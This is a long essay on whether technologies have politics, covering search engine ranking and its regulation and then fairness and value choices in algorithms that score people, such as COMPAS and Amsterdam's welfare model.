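Whether the politics is in the object or in the people around it has practical consequences, even though the question seems verbal. Suppose a newly elected council doesn't want to keep anyone out of the park but leaves the armrests on the benches. Anyone who looks for politics only in people's intentions may conclude that the exclusion ended with the election. Pitt could avoid this mistake by holding the new council responsible for leaving the benches as they are, but he would first have to notice that the benches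 were still excluding people.

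## Do search engines have politics?

A website that no search engine lists is still online, but hardly anyone who doesn't already know its address will find it. Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, that search engines systematically leave out certain sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Winner had allowed for both, with McCormick's foundry as an example of design and the town-hall steps as an example of accident.

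Before anyone types a query, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. It soon reaches pages that many others link to, but it can't reach a page with no incoming links unless somebody submits the address. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in 1999 that no engine covered more than about 16 per cent of the web. The engine then builds an index of the pages on which each word occurs. The index omits anything the crawler couldn't read, such as text inside an image. Finally, the engine ranks the pages that match a query. Few people look beyond the first page or two of results, so a site ranked four-hundredth is about as hidden as one the crawler never visited.

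Introna and Nissenbaum did not expect competition to correct this. Searchers who get ten decent results can't compare them with a better site that the engine left out, so they have no reason to switch. Introna and Nissenbaum also saw the web as a public good. An engine can prosper by pleasing most of its customers while dropping sites that matter to a small community.

Introna and Nissenbaum's first demand was that companies disclose their rules for indexing and ranking in terms ordinary users could follow. They also wanted public support for more inclusive search tools. Disclosure also helps cheats, who can adjust their pages to fit the rules. Introna and Nissenbaum accepted this, but thought such tricks would do less harm once people knew how each engine was biased. That seems too hopeful, since a searcher who understands the rules still sees only the results the tricks have produced.

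### Ranking by links

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), described the first version of Google while they were doctoral students at Stanford. Their ranking rule, PageRank, treats a link as a citation. A page scores well if many pages link to it, and better still if those pages have high scores themselves and link to few others. If there are N pages in all, the score of page A is

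PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T₁)/L(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/L(Tₙ)]

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, L(T) is the number of links going out from page T, and d is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Brin and Page printed the first term as 1 − d, but the scores add up to one, as they said, only if we divide that term by N. They explained the rule by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random, sometimes gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there.

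Suppose the web has only three pages. B and C each link to A, and A links to B. Every page gets 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the surfer's random jumps. C gets nothing more, because no page links to it. B gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times A's score, and A gets 0.05 plus 0.85 times the sum of B's and C's scores. Solving these equations gives the first row below. The other rows show the scores after changing the damping factor or adding a link.

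| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original links, d = 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Original links, d = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| A links to C as well as B, d = 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

C's low score has nothing to do with its content, and its author may be the only one of the three who knows the subject. B is also poorly linked, but its one incoming link comes from the top-ranked page. Lowering the damping factor more than triples C's score without changing the order of the pages. Adding a link from A to C raises C's score further and lowers B's. The scores always add up to one, so a page's score can rise only if another's falls.

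*Does Google shape what we know?* calls this mechanism neutral because it is an algorithm. It does apply the same rule to every page, and A's rank doesn't depend on anyone at Google favoring it. But the rule counts only the opinions of people who make links, and in 1998 most people had no website. Brin and Page also pointed out that the bored surfer could restart from a chosen page or group of pages, which would allow personal rankings and make cheating harder. Whoever chose those pages would raise the scores of everything they linked to. Google has since combined PageRank with many other signals, most of them secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat this exercise on its present rankings.

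Two years before Google began selling advertisements beside its results, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". In their prototype, a search for "cellular phone" put a study of how phones distract drivers near the top, and they doubted that an engine selling phone advertisements could justify such a result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that one major engine did not return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that query. An engine could also slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, which would be very hard to detect.

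The bias that Brin and Page feared comes from a search engine's source of income, although the word "inherently" makes their warning sound like Winner's second claim. A university running the same program would have no advertisers to please, which is why they wanted at least one competitive engine to stay in academia.

### Searching for "black girls"

In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble (2018) describes searching Google for "black girls" to find something that would interest a group of girls who were visiting her. She got a page of pornography, and had seen similar results in about 2011. Noble also reported that a search for "white girls" produced very different results, and that people who began typing a question about Black women got suggestions such as why these women were "so angry".

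Her other examples include a 2016 image search in which "three black teenagers" brought up police mugshots and "three white teenagers" brought up smiling models. She also discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015. Roof wrote that he had searched for "black on White crime" and found the site of a white supremacist group, the Council of Conservative Citizens. An engine that put official statistics first would have shown him that most white murder victims are killed by white people.

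Noble had worked in advertising, where, she told Digital Trends, people discussed "how to game Google for our clients". This experience shaped her explanation. Pornographers had the money and skill to compete for the words "black girls", which the girls themselves lacked. She argued that Google had little reason to intervene because it made its money from advertising, and that its dominance left users few other places to search. Users also trusted the results as a fair guide to what exists, as they would a library catalogue. Noble concluded that people need publicly funded alternatives to commercial search.

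Google usually answered such complaints by saying that its results reflect what is on the web and how people describe it. By 2012, however, it had changed its algorithm, and pornography no longer dominated the first page for "black girls". This change is better evidence for Winner's first claim than the original result, because it shows that Google could rank the results differently and ordinary searches would still work. Google did not have to put pornography first, even though the web contained a great deal of it labelled with those words.

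Noble's examples are less useful for judging how common the problem was. They are single searches from particular days, chosen because the results were shocking, and results for the same words vary with time and place. Measuring how often an engine treats one group worse than another would take thousands of searches selected in advance. Correcting results after complaints also favours groups whose members have an audience.

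### Do rankings change minds?

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change how people vote. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates and stated a preference, then researched them on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order differed. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the rival first, and a control group saw a mixed order. Their paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, reports that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in the same series, reports that the five experiments had 4,556 participants in total, in the United States and India.

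The percentage measures the increase in the candidate's support relative to the number of people who already preferred her. If 50 people in a group of 100 prefer her before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20 per cent, although only ten people have changed their minds.

According to the 2025 paper, people trust the top results out of habit. Most searches ask for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people extend that trust to questions that have no single right answer. Noticing the bias may not protect them. In an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, described in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the 8.6 per cent who recognised the bias shifted their opinions even further, on average, than those who did not. They were a small group and may have differed from the others in other ways, but the result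 is evidence against the idea that disclosure would protect searchers.

The American participants chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia. Most knew almost nothing about either candidate, and the search results were their only source of information. The experiments therefore show how far an extreme ranking can sway people who have little other information. They are not evidence that Google has ranked candidates this way, and real voters can also turn to friends, television and their party.

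*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) later measured what Google shows people in everyday use. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw. The study collected 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 American elections and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. *Nature* published it in 2023, with slightly smaller samples. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats in a panel of Twitter users) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), then compared the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

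| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News they visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap of 0.037 is about the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* on this scale, while 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Differences in what people searched for and in characteristics such as age explained much of the small gap in what Google showed them. Unreliable news appeared on only about 2 per cent of results pages in 2018 and less than 1 per cent in 2020. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people's own choices, much more than Google's ranking, led them to partisan news.

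This is good evidence against the fear that Google shows each party its own version of the news. But a comparison between Republicans and Democrats cannot detect a slant that both see. If Google put the same five newspapers at the top for everyone, the comparison would find no difference, even though Google would have great power over every other newspaper. Epstein and Robertson's experiments concern that kind of ranking, so the two sets of findings don't conflict.

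### The case for bias

Eric Goldman, an American law professor, accepted much of what these critics describe, including that ranking algorithms create winners and losers, but he opposed regulating the algorithms (Goldman, 2006, *Search Engine Bias Article*). His essay *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* argues that search engines make editorial choices, as newspapers do, even though they automate most of the work, and that these choices inevitably bias the results. Goldman thought this bias necessary and desirable, because without editorial choices spam would fill the first page of results. He saw the most danger in everyone being shown the same site in first place, and expected personalised rankings to solve this problem.

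This forecast has done badly for news. More than a decade later, Robertson and colleagues found that Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats much the same range of sources.

The rest of the argument is stronger, and others have made it too. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, quoted on the blog The Technium, wrote that systematically favouring some content "isn't a defect for a search engine–it's the point". *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?* adds that Google's rivals also select and order what they show, so bias can't come only from Google's size. On this view, engines compete by offering different biases, and searchers choose the one they find useful.

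If every ranking favours something, saying that Google's does is not a criticism. Even a random order favours whoever publishes the most pages. Stopping there would empty the first claim of content, as Pitt feared would happen if everything people make carried values.

But the first claim also requires a workable alternative, and Goldman's argument implies there was one, because an engine that makes editorial choices could have made others. That leaves the questions of who gained from the choices and how much depended on them. An alphabetical list of plumbers favours AAA Plumbing, which hardly matters if the list hangs in a library. If nine out of ten people in town find their plumber through it, the firms at the bottom have a grievance, because they shouldn't have to rename themselves to get work.

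Goldman's comparison with newspapers also depends on readers being able to choose another paper. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default engine on their devices. Google is appealing, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If the ruling stands, Google's share of searches is weaker evidence that people prefer its bias, since many of them never chose Google.

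Every ranking favours some pages over others, but that doesn't excuse every kind of favouritism. A search engine has to rank useful pages above useless ones, and it can do that without favouring its owner's pages.

### What regulators require

The European Union has turned that last distinction into law. Its Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a decision of 23 July, found that Google Search did this for shopping comparison, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games, and ordered Google to stop. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million, 0.13 per cent of the parent company's turnover. The order may cost Google more than the fine.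 Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, reports that Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue.

This is close to the hidden bias that Brin and Page described in 1998. It meets the standard for the first claim better than most cases do, because the Commission named the services that gained, the kind of competitor that lost, and an alternative design in which Google treats both alike.

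That design would also favour some businesses over others. Google told Rao that its travel results let people book directly, without an intermediary's fee, and that removing them had led to far fewer bookings and a loss of tourism revenue. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but sending travellers to comparison sites does help those sites, and some hotels would rather take bookings directly. The rule determines whether Google may put its own service first, but not whether hotels or comparison sites should get that place.

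The American remedies mostly address which companies can compete to rank results, rather than what appears on the results page. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine and ordered it to share part of its index, and some data on how people use its results, with qualified competitors. The data matter because search engines rank results partly using records of what people clicked on, and an engine with few users has few such records. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, though he later limited such contracts to one year.

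Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that this leaves Google with its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states in the case have asked the appeal court to ban the payments, arguing that Google otherwise stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google and the Justice Department are both appealing, and have asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

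The European Commission also requires Google to share search data with competitors. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection that the anonymisation is too weak to keep users' searches private. Sharing the data would spread the power to rank results among more companies, but it might weaken users' privacy.

Introna and Nissenbaum first asked for a public explanation of the rules in terms that most users could understand, and none of these measures provides one. More competitors would help a neglected site only if one of them ranked it higher, and companies competing for the same advertisers may well make similar choices.

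### Answers instead of links

Since 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links for many searches. The Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found a summary on about 18 per cent of their Google searches. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits and on a source cited in the summary in only 1 per cent. When it had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. Google objected that the searches were not representative.

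Pew could not tell how much of the difference the summaries caused, because they tend to appear for longer questions, which people may search for in a different way. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), an earlier experiment, avoided that problem by randomly assigning 421 people to see biased search results with or without a box at the top that answered their question. Those who saw the box clicked on 21 per cent fewer results on average (3.35 against 4.25). The box also seemed to increase the shift in votes, from 44.1 to 48.7 per cent, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The ranking beneath the box was already so biased that the box may have had little room to increase the shift.

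The summaries Pew studied used the most famous sites about as much as the ordinary results did. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15 per cent of the sources in the summaries and 17 per cent of the ordinary results. The larger change is in what a good position is worth. A site near the top of a list of links could expect visitors, and could show them advertisements or ask them to subscribe, but a site cited in a summary may supply the answer and get no visitors. In the three-page example, C went unseen because nobody linked to it, whereas now even a site that ranks well can lose its readers.

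Searchers also lose the chance to compare answers. Hu and colleagues, in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Some result pages showed both an AI summary and a featured snippet, an older kind of box that quotes one website. The two were inconsistent in 33 per cent of these cases, and a parent who read only the first box would not learn about the inconsistency. Only 11 per cent of the summaries and 7 per cent of the snippets included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

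Rijo notes that the Commission's July finding did not cover AI Overviews. A summary does not obviously rank one company's service above another's, so a rule about equal treatment in ranking fits it poorly. In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for these answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse while still appearing in ordinary search results. Under those terms, a newspaper that gets much of its traffic from Google could refuse only by disappearing from the search results where most people look for it.

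## Where do political choices enter an algorithm that judges people?

Courts and welfare offices use algorithms to score people. A bail score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again before trial, and a benefits score estimates how likely a claim is to contain fraud or a mistake. Engineers usually give a learning algorithm records of past cases and have it search for a scoring rule that fits them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Engineers and officials settle much of the rule before the search begins, even though the result can look like a fact about the people in the records.

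### What to predict, and from which records

A judge setting bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime if released. No court has a record of every crime, so the builders of a bail score usually predict arrests instead. As a result, people who live where police make many arrests get higher scores than people who do the same things elsewhere. A welfare office also has to choose whether to search its records for signs that a claimant received too much, which saves public money, or too little, which costs money but helps people who don't know what they are entitled to.

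In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) gives an extreme example of a badly chosen problem. Two researchers trained a program to tell convicted criminals from other people by their ID photographs. Police and courts decide whom to stop, charge and convict, so a program trained to recognise convicts partly learns whom the police suspected. In Stinson's view, choosing this problem already favoured the police over the people they police.

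The choice of records poses a similar problem, because a welfare office knows only about the fraud it looked for. If caseworkers mostly investigated single mothers, most of the proven fraud in the files will involve single mothers, and the algorithm will treat single motherhood as a warning sign. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

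Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and it sorts bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' attitudes, as when caseworkers' old suspicions end up in the training records. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from forcing a vague idea into exact terms. For example, a screen with room for ten options hides the eleventh, and an official has to invent a number for "cooperative" because a fraud model needs one. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when users can't read its written instructions.

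Stinson found these categories hard to apply to Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city plan road repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. One could blame the existing inequality, the app's dependence on certain phones, or the designers' wrong guess about who would use it. She proposed asking separately where in a system the bias is and who, if anyone, is to blame. This avoids the habit, familiar from the Moses story, of looking for a guilty designer first.

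### Is the bias only in the data?

In June 2020 a picture spread on Twitter in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a blurred but easily recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that most of the program's training photographs showed white people, and that the same program trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, answered that the harms of machine learning do not all come from biased datasets, and that scholars had explained this many times.

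LeCun was right that missing faces matter. Gebru's best-known study, with Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial programs were far worse at identifying the gender of Black women than of white men, and the usual explanation is that the training data contained too few Black and female faces. But the Obama picture also involved a choice about whether the program should return one face or several. If one in ten of the training photographs had shown a Black face, a program that always returned the most likely face for a blurred image might still have returned a white one nearly every time. A program that returned several candidates would at least have shown the user that more than one face fit the blurred image.

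Sometimes the data contain no errors to correct. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils who were learning online into classes by surname. The boards had not yet hired enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The names were all correct, and Stinson points out that fixing the data would have meant changing the children's surnames. Drawing lots would have spread the delay more evenly. Stinson had also supervised an exam at a university that sorted students into halls by surname. All but one of the roughly 80 students in her hall whose surnames began with Z were Asian, but the sorting did no harm because every hall had the same desks and lighting.

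In 2020 Britain cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. Officials used an algorithm to bring teachers' grades into line with each school's past results. Although those results were complete, the model could not give a pupil the top grade, however good the pupil, if nobody at the school had ever earned it. On average, grades rose at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods, and the government dropped the algorithm after days of protest. Officials had wanted the year's grades as a whole to resemble those of earlier years, and the model achieved this partly by lowering the grades of strong pupils at schools with weak past results.

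### What an average rewards

A learning algorithm also needs an objective function, the quantity it maximises or minimises as it searches for a rule. Engineers often choose accuracy averaged over everyone in the data, and Stinson argues that this choice favours majorities. Suppose a town has a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent, and the algorithm has found two candidate rules for spotting fraudulent claims.

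| | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Rule 2 | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |

An algorithm that maximises average accuracy picks Rule 1, although it is wrong about four in ten members of the minority. If the town has 10,000 claimants, Rule 1 makes 850 mistakes, 400 of them about the minority, while Rule 2 makes 1,050, of which 150 are about the minority. Switching to Rule 2 would mean 250 fewer mistakes about the minority and 450 more about the majority. People can defend Rule 1 by counting every mistake equally, or Rule 2 by holding that no group should bear a mistake rate of 40 per cent, and more accurate records would not settle their disagreement.

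LeCun's diagnosis suggests adding more minority cases to the training data, which would change the result here. Once the minority makes up more than a sixth of the data, Rule 2 has the higher average. But the town is still 90 per cent majority, so the engineers have in effect decided to count each mistake about a minority claimant more heavily. They could have made the same decision openly by rewriting the objective function.

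Stinson's other example is a standard method for sorting data points into clusters. It places a centre in each cluster so that the total distance from points to centres is as small as possible. A council could use the same rule to place benefits offices. Suppose a town has two districts ten kilometres apart, each with 450 claimants, and a village of 20 claimants lies another twenty kilometres down the road. If the council can afford two offices and wants to minimise total travel, it will put one in each district. The villagers then travel 20 kilometres each and everyone else travels none, for a total of 400 kilometres. Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues, whom Stinson cites, changed the objective to protect the smaller group. If the council instead tries to keep the worst-off group's average journey short, it will put one office in the village and one halfway between the two districts. Nobody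 then travels more than five kilometres, but the total rises to 4,500.

Stinson placed maximising average accuracy under Winner's second claim because it is "strongly compatible with prioritizing the needs of the majority". It fits the first claim better, because Ghadiri and colleagues could protect the smaller group with a simple change to the objective function. Averages are also harmless in many uses. Stinson grants that they make sense when people cluster around a single middle value, but are less justifiable when the data form several clusters or have long tails.

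### Where to draw the line

A score affects nobody until someone sets a threshold above which the court detains a defendant or the welfare office opens an investigation. In bail decisions, a low threshold jails more people who would have caused no trouble, and they may lose their jobs while they wait for trial. A high threshold exposes more people to crimes committed by defendants who were released. Philosophers call the chance of acting on a wrong conclusion inductive risk, and how much is acceptable depends on the harm a mistake would do. More mistakes are acceptable in a program that detects people to switch on an office light than in one that detects them to steer a car.

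Introna and Wood (2004), in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, used Winner's thesis to examine thresholds in facial recognition. These systems compare a face on camera with a database and raise an alarm if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In US government tests in 2002 with good indoor photographs, the best system picked the right person out of 37,437 in 73 per cent of cases. The leading systems identified 62 per cent of people aged 18 to 22 but 74 per cent of those aged 38 to 42. A separate study found that Black and Asian faces were easier to identify than white ones.

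Introna and Wood expected this apparent advantage to become a burden. Guards who face constant false alarms will demand a stricter threshold. The groups whose faces the system picks out more easily will then set off more of the remaining alarms, and guards will take each alarm more seriously because alarms have become rare. At Fresno airport in California, the system raised about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. It flagged one man who, according to an executive of the company that installed it, looked as if he might be from the Middle East. The FBI detained him, and he missed his flight and spent the night in a hotel.

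Part of this argument is statistically sound. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped similarity scores, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher. At a threshold one standard deviation above the lower average, members of the higher-scoring group set off the alarm 1.3 times as often as members of the other group. At three standard deviations, the ratio is 1.9. But the tests measured how often a system recognised people who were in its database, not how often it mistook strangers for them, and a distinctive face might be harder to confuse with someone else's. Introna and Wood had no figures on false alarms by race, and the Fresno case may be better evidence about the FBI in the year after the September 11 attacks than about the software.

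Introna and Wood made a stronger case about scrutiny, calling facial recognition a "silent technology". A government that wants to build a motorway consults the public and commissions impact studies, but it can add facial recognition to existing cameras without anyone noticing. The company that sells the software usually keeps the code secret, and few people could interpret it even if it were published.

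Officials also decide what a flag leads to. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's welfare department is testing a model that picks claims for review, and the department promises that staff will make all the decisions. This protects claimants from losing money because of a score alone, but the model still helps determine who goes through the stress of a review. If staff review only the claims it picks, they will find mistakes only there, and the next version of the model may learn from unrepresentative data. The department could reduce this problem by also reviewing some claims at random, although that would put more honest claimants through a review.

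### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants did reoffend.

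Both sides had their figures right. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that, as later work showed, a score can satisfy both standards only in trivial cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova demonstrated the conflict with an identity that links four quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate (p) is the share of a group who reoffend. Northpointe's measure was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. ProPublica's main complaint was about the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ.

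To see why, suppose the score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
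| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

An innocent member of Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of Group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A court could lower Group A's rate of wrongful flags to Group B's 0.17 without making the flags less reliable, but the score would then miss 74 per cent of Group A's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent. Or it could flag people in Group B more freely until their rate matched Group A's 0.40. If the score still caught 180 of Group B's reoffenders, only 39 per cent of its flags there would be correct. This would wrongly flag another 160 people and help nobody in Group A. The entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same defect in many fairness measures, which often achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off.

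People affected by the score have reason to prefer different measures. A defendant who would not reoffend cares most about the false positive rate. A judge acting on a flag wants to know how often flags are correct. Future victims have the most to lose when the score misses a reoffender. This conflict would remain without the algorithm, because the identity holds for any yes-or-no judgement about people, including a judge's unaided decision. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

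The base rates also depend on the first choice, what to predict. In Broward County about 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended within two years, but "reoffended" meant that police had arrested and charged them again. If police watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing. The arithmetic would still be correct, but it would apply to arrests rather than to the crimes the judge wanted to know about.

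### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these problems when they built Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for further investigation. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a model that used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and says an employee would check its results. The Netherlands had reason to be careful because an algorithm had been central to a childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned.

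When tests showed that Smart Check was biased, the city revised it. The city then tried it on real applications, and some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city scrapped the model and, in response to a public records request, released several versions of it and data on how each had judged applicants. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* analysed them and published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the story, says the city had spent a vast amount of time and money on the project and found in the pilot that the model was neither fair nor effective.

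The first claim fits this case well. The builders could change which groups the model wrongly flagged, so fraud detection did not require one particular pattern of mistakes. But they could not fully control the pattern, because correcting a model on old applications does not guarantee the same result with new applicants. Scrapping the model did not make the old system fair. Somebody still has to decide which applications to investigate, and caseworkers can have biases that nobody has measured. The model's mistakes were at least easy to count, which is partly why the city could reject it.

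### Value-laden and political

Choosing thresholds and fairness measures obviously involves values. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2023) made the less obvious argument that the learning itself does too, using recidivism scores as her main case. Countless rules fit the same past cases but give different predictions for the next one, so engineers must add assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules. Defenders of value-free science call such preferences "epistemic" because they serve the search for truth, and distinguish them from social values. Johnson denied that anyone can separate the two. In one of her examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug although its trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Assuming one metabolism for everyone seemed simple,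 but it treated the male body as the standard.

Johnson's second argument was from inductive risk. Any rule may be wrong, so somebody must decide how much confidence is enough, and that decision depends on how bad the mistakes would be.

Sterkenburg thought the first argument was too hasty. His example was a program that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in other parts too. This assumption went beyond the data, as Johnson says such assumptions must, but it is a claim about the shapes of digits, and the engineers had good reason to think it true. Sterkenburg also pointed to general theorems. If an algorithm chooses from a sufficiently limited set of rules, it will probably find one that does nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the set, provided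 the new cases come from the same source as the old. An engineer can rely on such a theorem whatever the social setting.

Sterkenburg nevertheless reached much the same conclusion as Johnson by examining the engineers' work. LeCun's team measured error by squaring it, partly because their training method could not work with a simple count of wrong answers. They also had to judge whether digits on mail from one post office in Buffalo were representative enough. Neither choice followed from the search for truth. Sterkenburg did not answer the argument from inductive risk, which he noted philosophers generally regard as the strongest. That argument seems to be enough by itself for bail scores, since nobody can use one without deciding how many mistaken detentions to accept.

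Not every choice of this kind is political in Winner's sense. The first claim requires a workable alternative and a group that gains or loses by the choice. The bail threshold, the base rate measured in arrests and the A-level model's use of school records all meet that standard. Squaring the errors of a digit reader was a practical decision, and it is hard to name anyone who gained power over anyone else by it. Sterkenburg left open whether such conveniences belong with ethical and social values at all. If the digit reader is political, it is mostly because the post office decided to replace the people who used to read the envelopes.

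Badino (2022), in *Notes for a Political Epistemology of Algorithms*, would reject this division. He argued that some ways of producing knowledge are "constitutively and not only derivatively political", and that algorithms tend to be of this kind. Algorithmic fairness is one of his two main examples. His claim is plausible for a bail score, which a court obtains to act on. But if it were extended to every program that finds patterns, the word "political" would no longer distinguish a score that can put someone in jail from a program that recognizes digits.

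Winner's definition also covers authority, and scoring systems can change who holds it even when they make fewer mistakes than the people they assist. A caseworker who suspects a claimant can explain why, and a superior can overrule her. When a score is used, much of their authority passes to whoever chose the target, the objective and the threshold. Amsterdam released its model so outsiders could examine those choices, but Northpointe treated the formula behind COMPAS as a trade secret. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to prison in Wisconsin had consulted his COMPAS score, though neither of them could find out how the company had weighed Loomis's answers. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016.

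## Can a system that keeps changing have politics?

A bail score applies the same formula to every defendant until somebody replaces it, but a social media feed changes constantly. The platform predicts what each person will respond to and revises its predictions as people click, so two friends who open the same app see different posts, and both see something else an hour later. Chatbot developers also retrain their models, rewrite the models' instructions and adapt the answers to individual users. Winner's examples were mostly durable things, which can keep a choice in place for decades. It is less obvious how a system that keeps changing could do the same.

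### Arendt's table

Longo and Coeckelbergh think algorithms have politics, but not in the way a bridge does. They start from "forms of life", a phrase Winner borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein argued that speaking a language is part of a way of living. The word "promise", for example, means something only among people who make promises and hold one another to them. Winner thought technologies such as the telephone also become part of a way of living, once people rely on them for work, friendships and emergencies.

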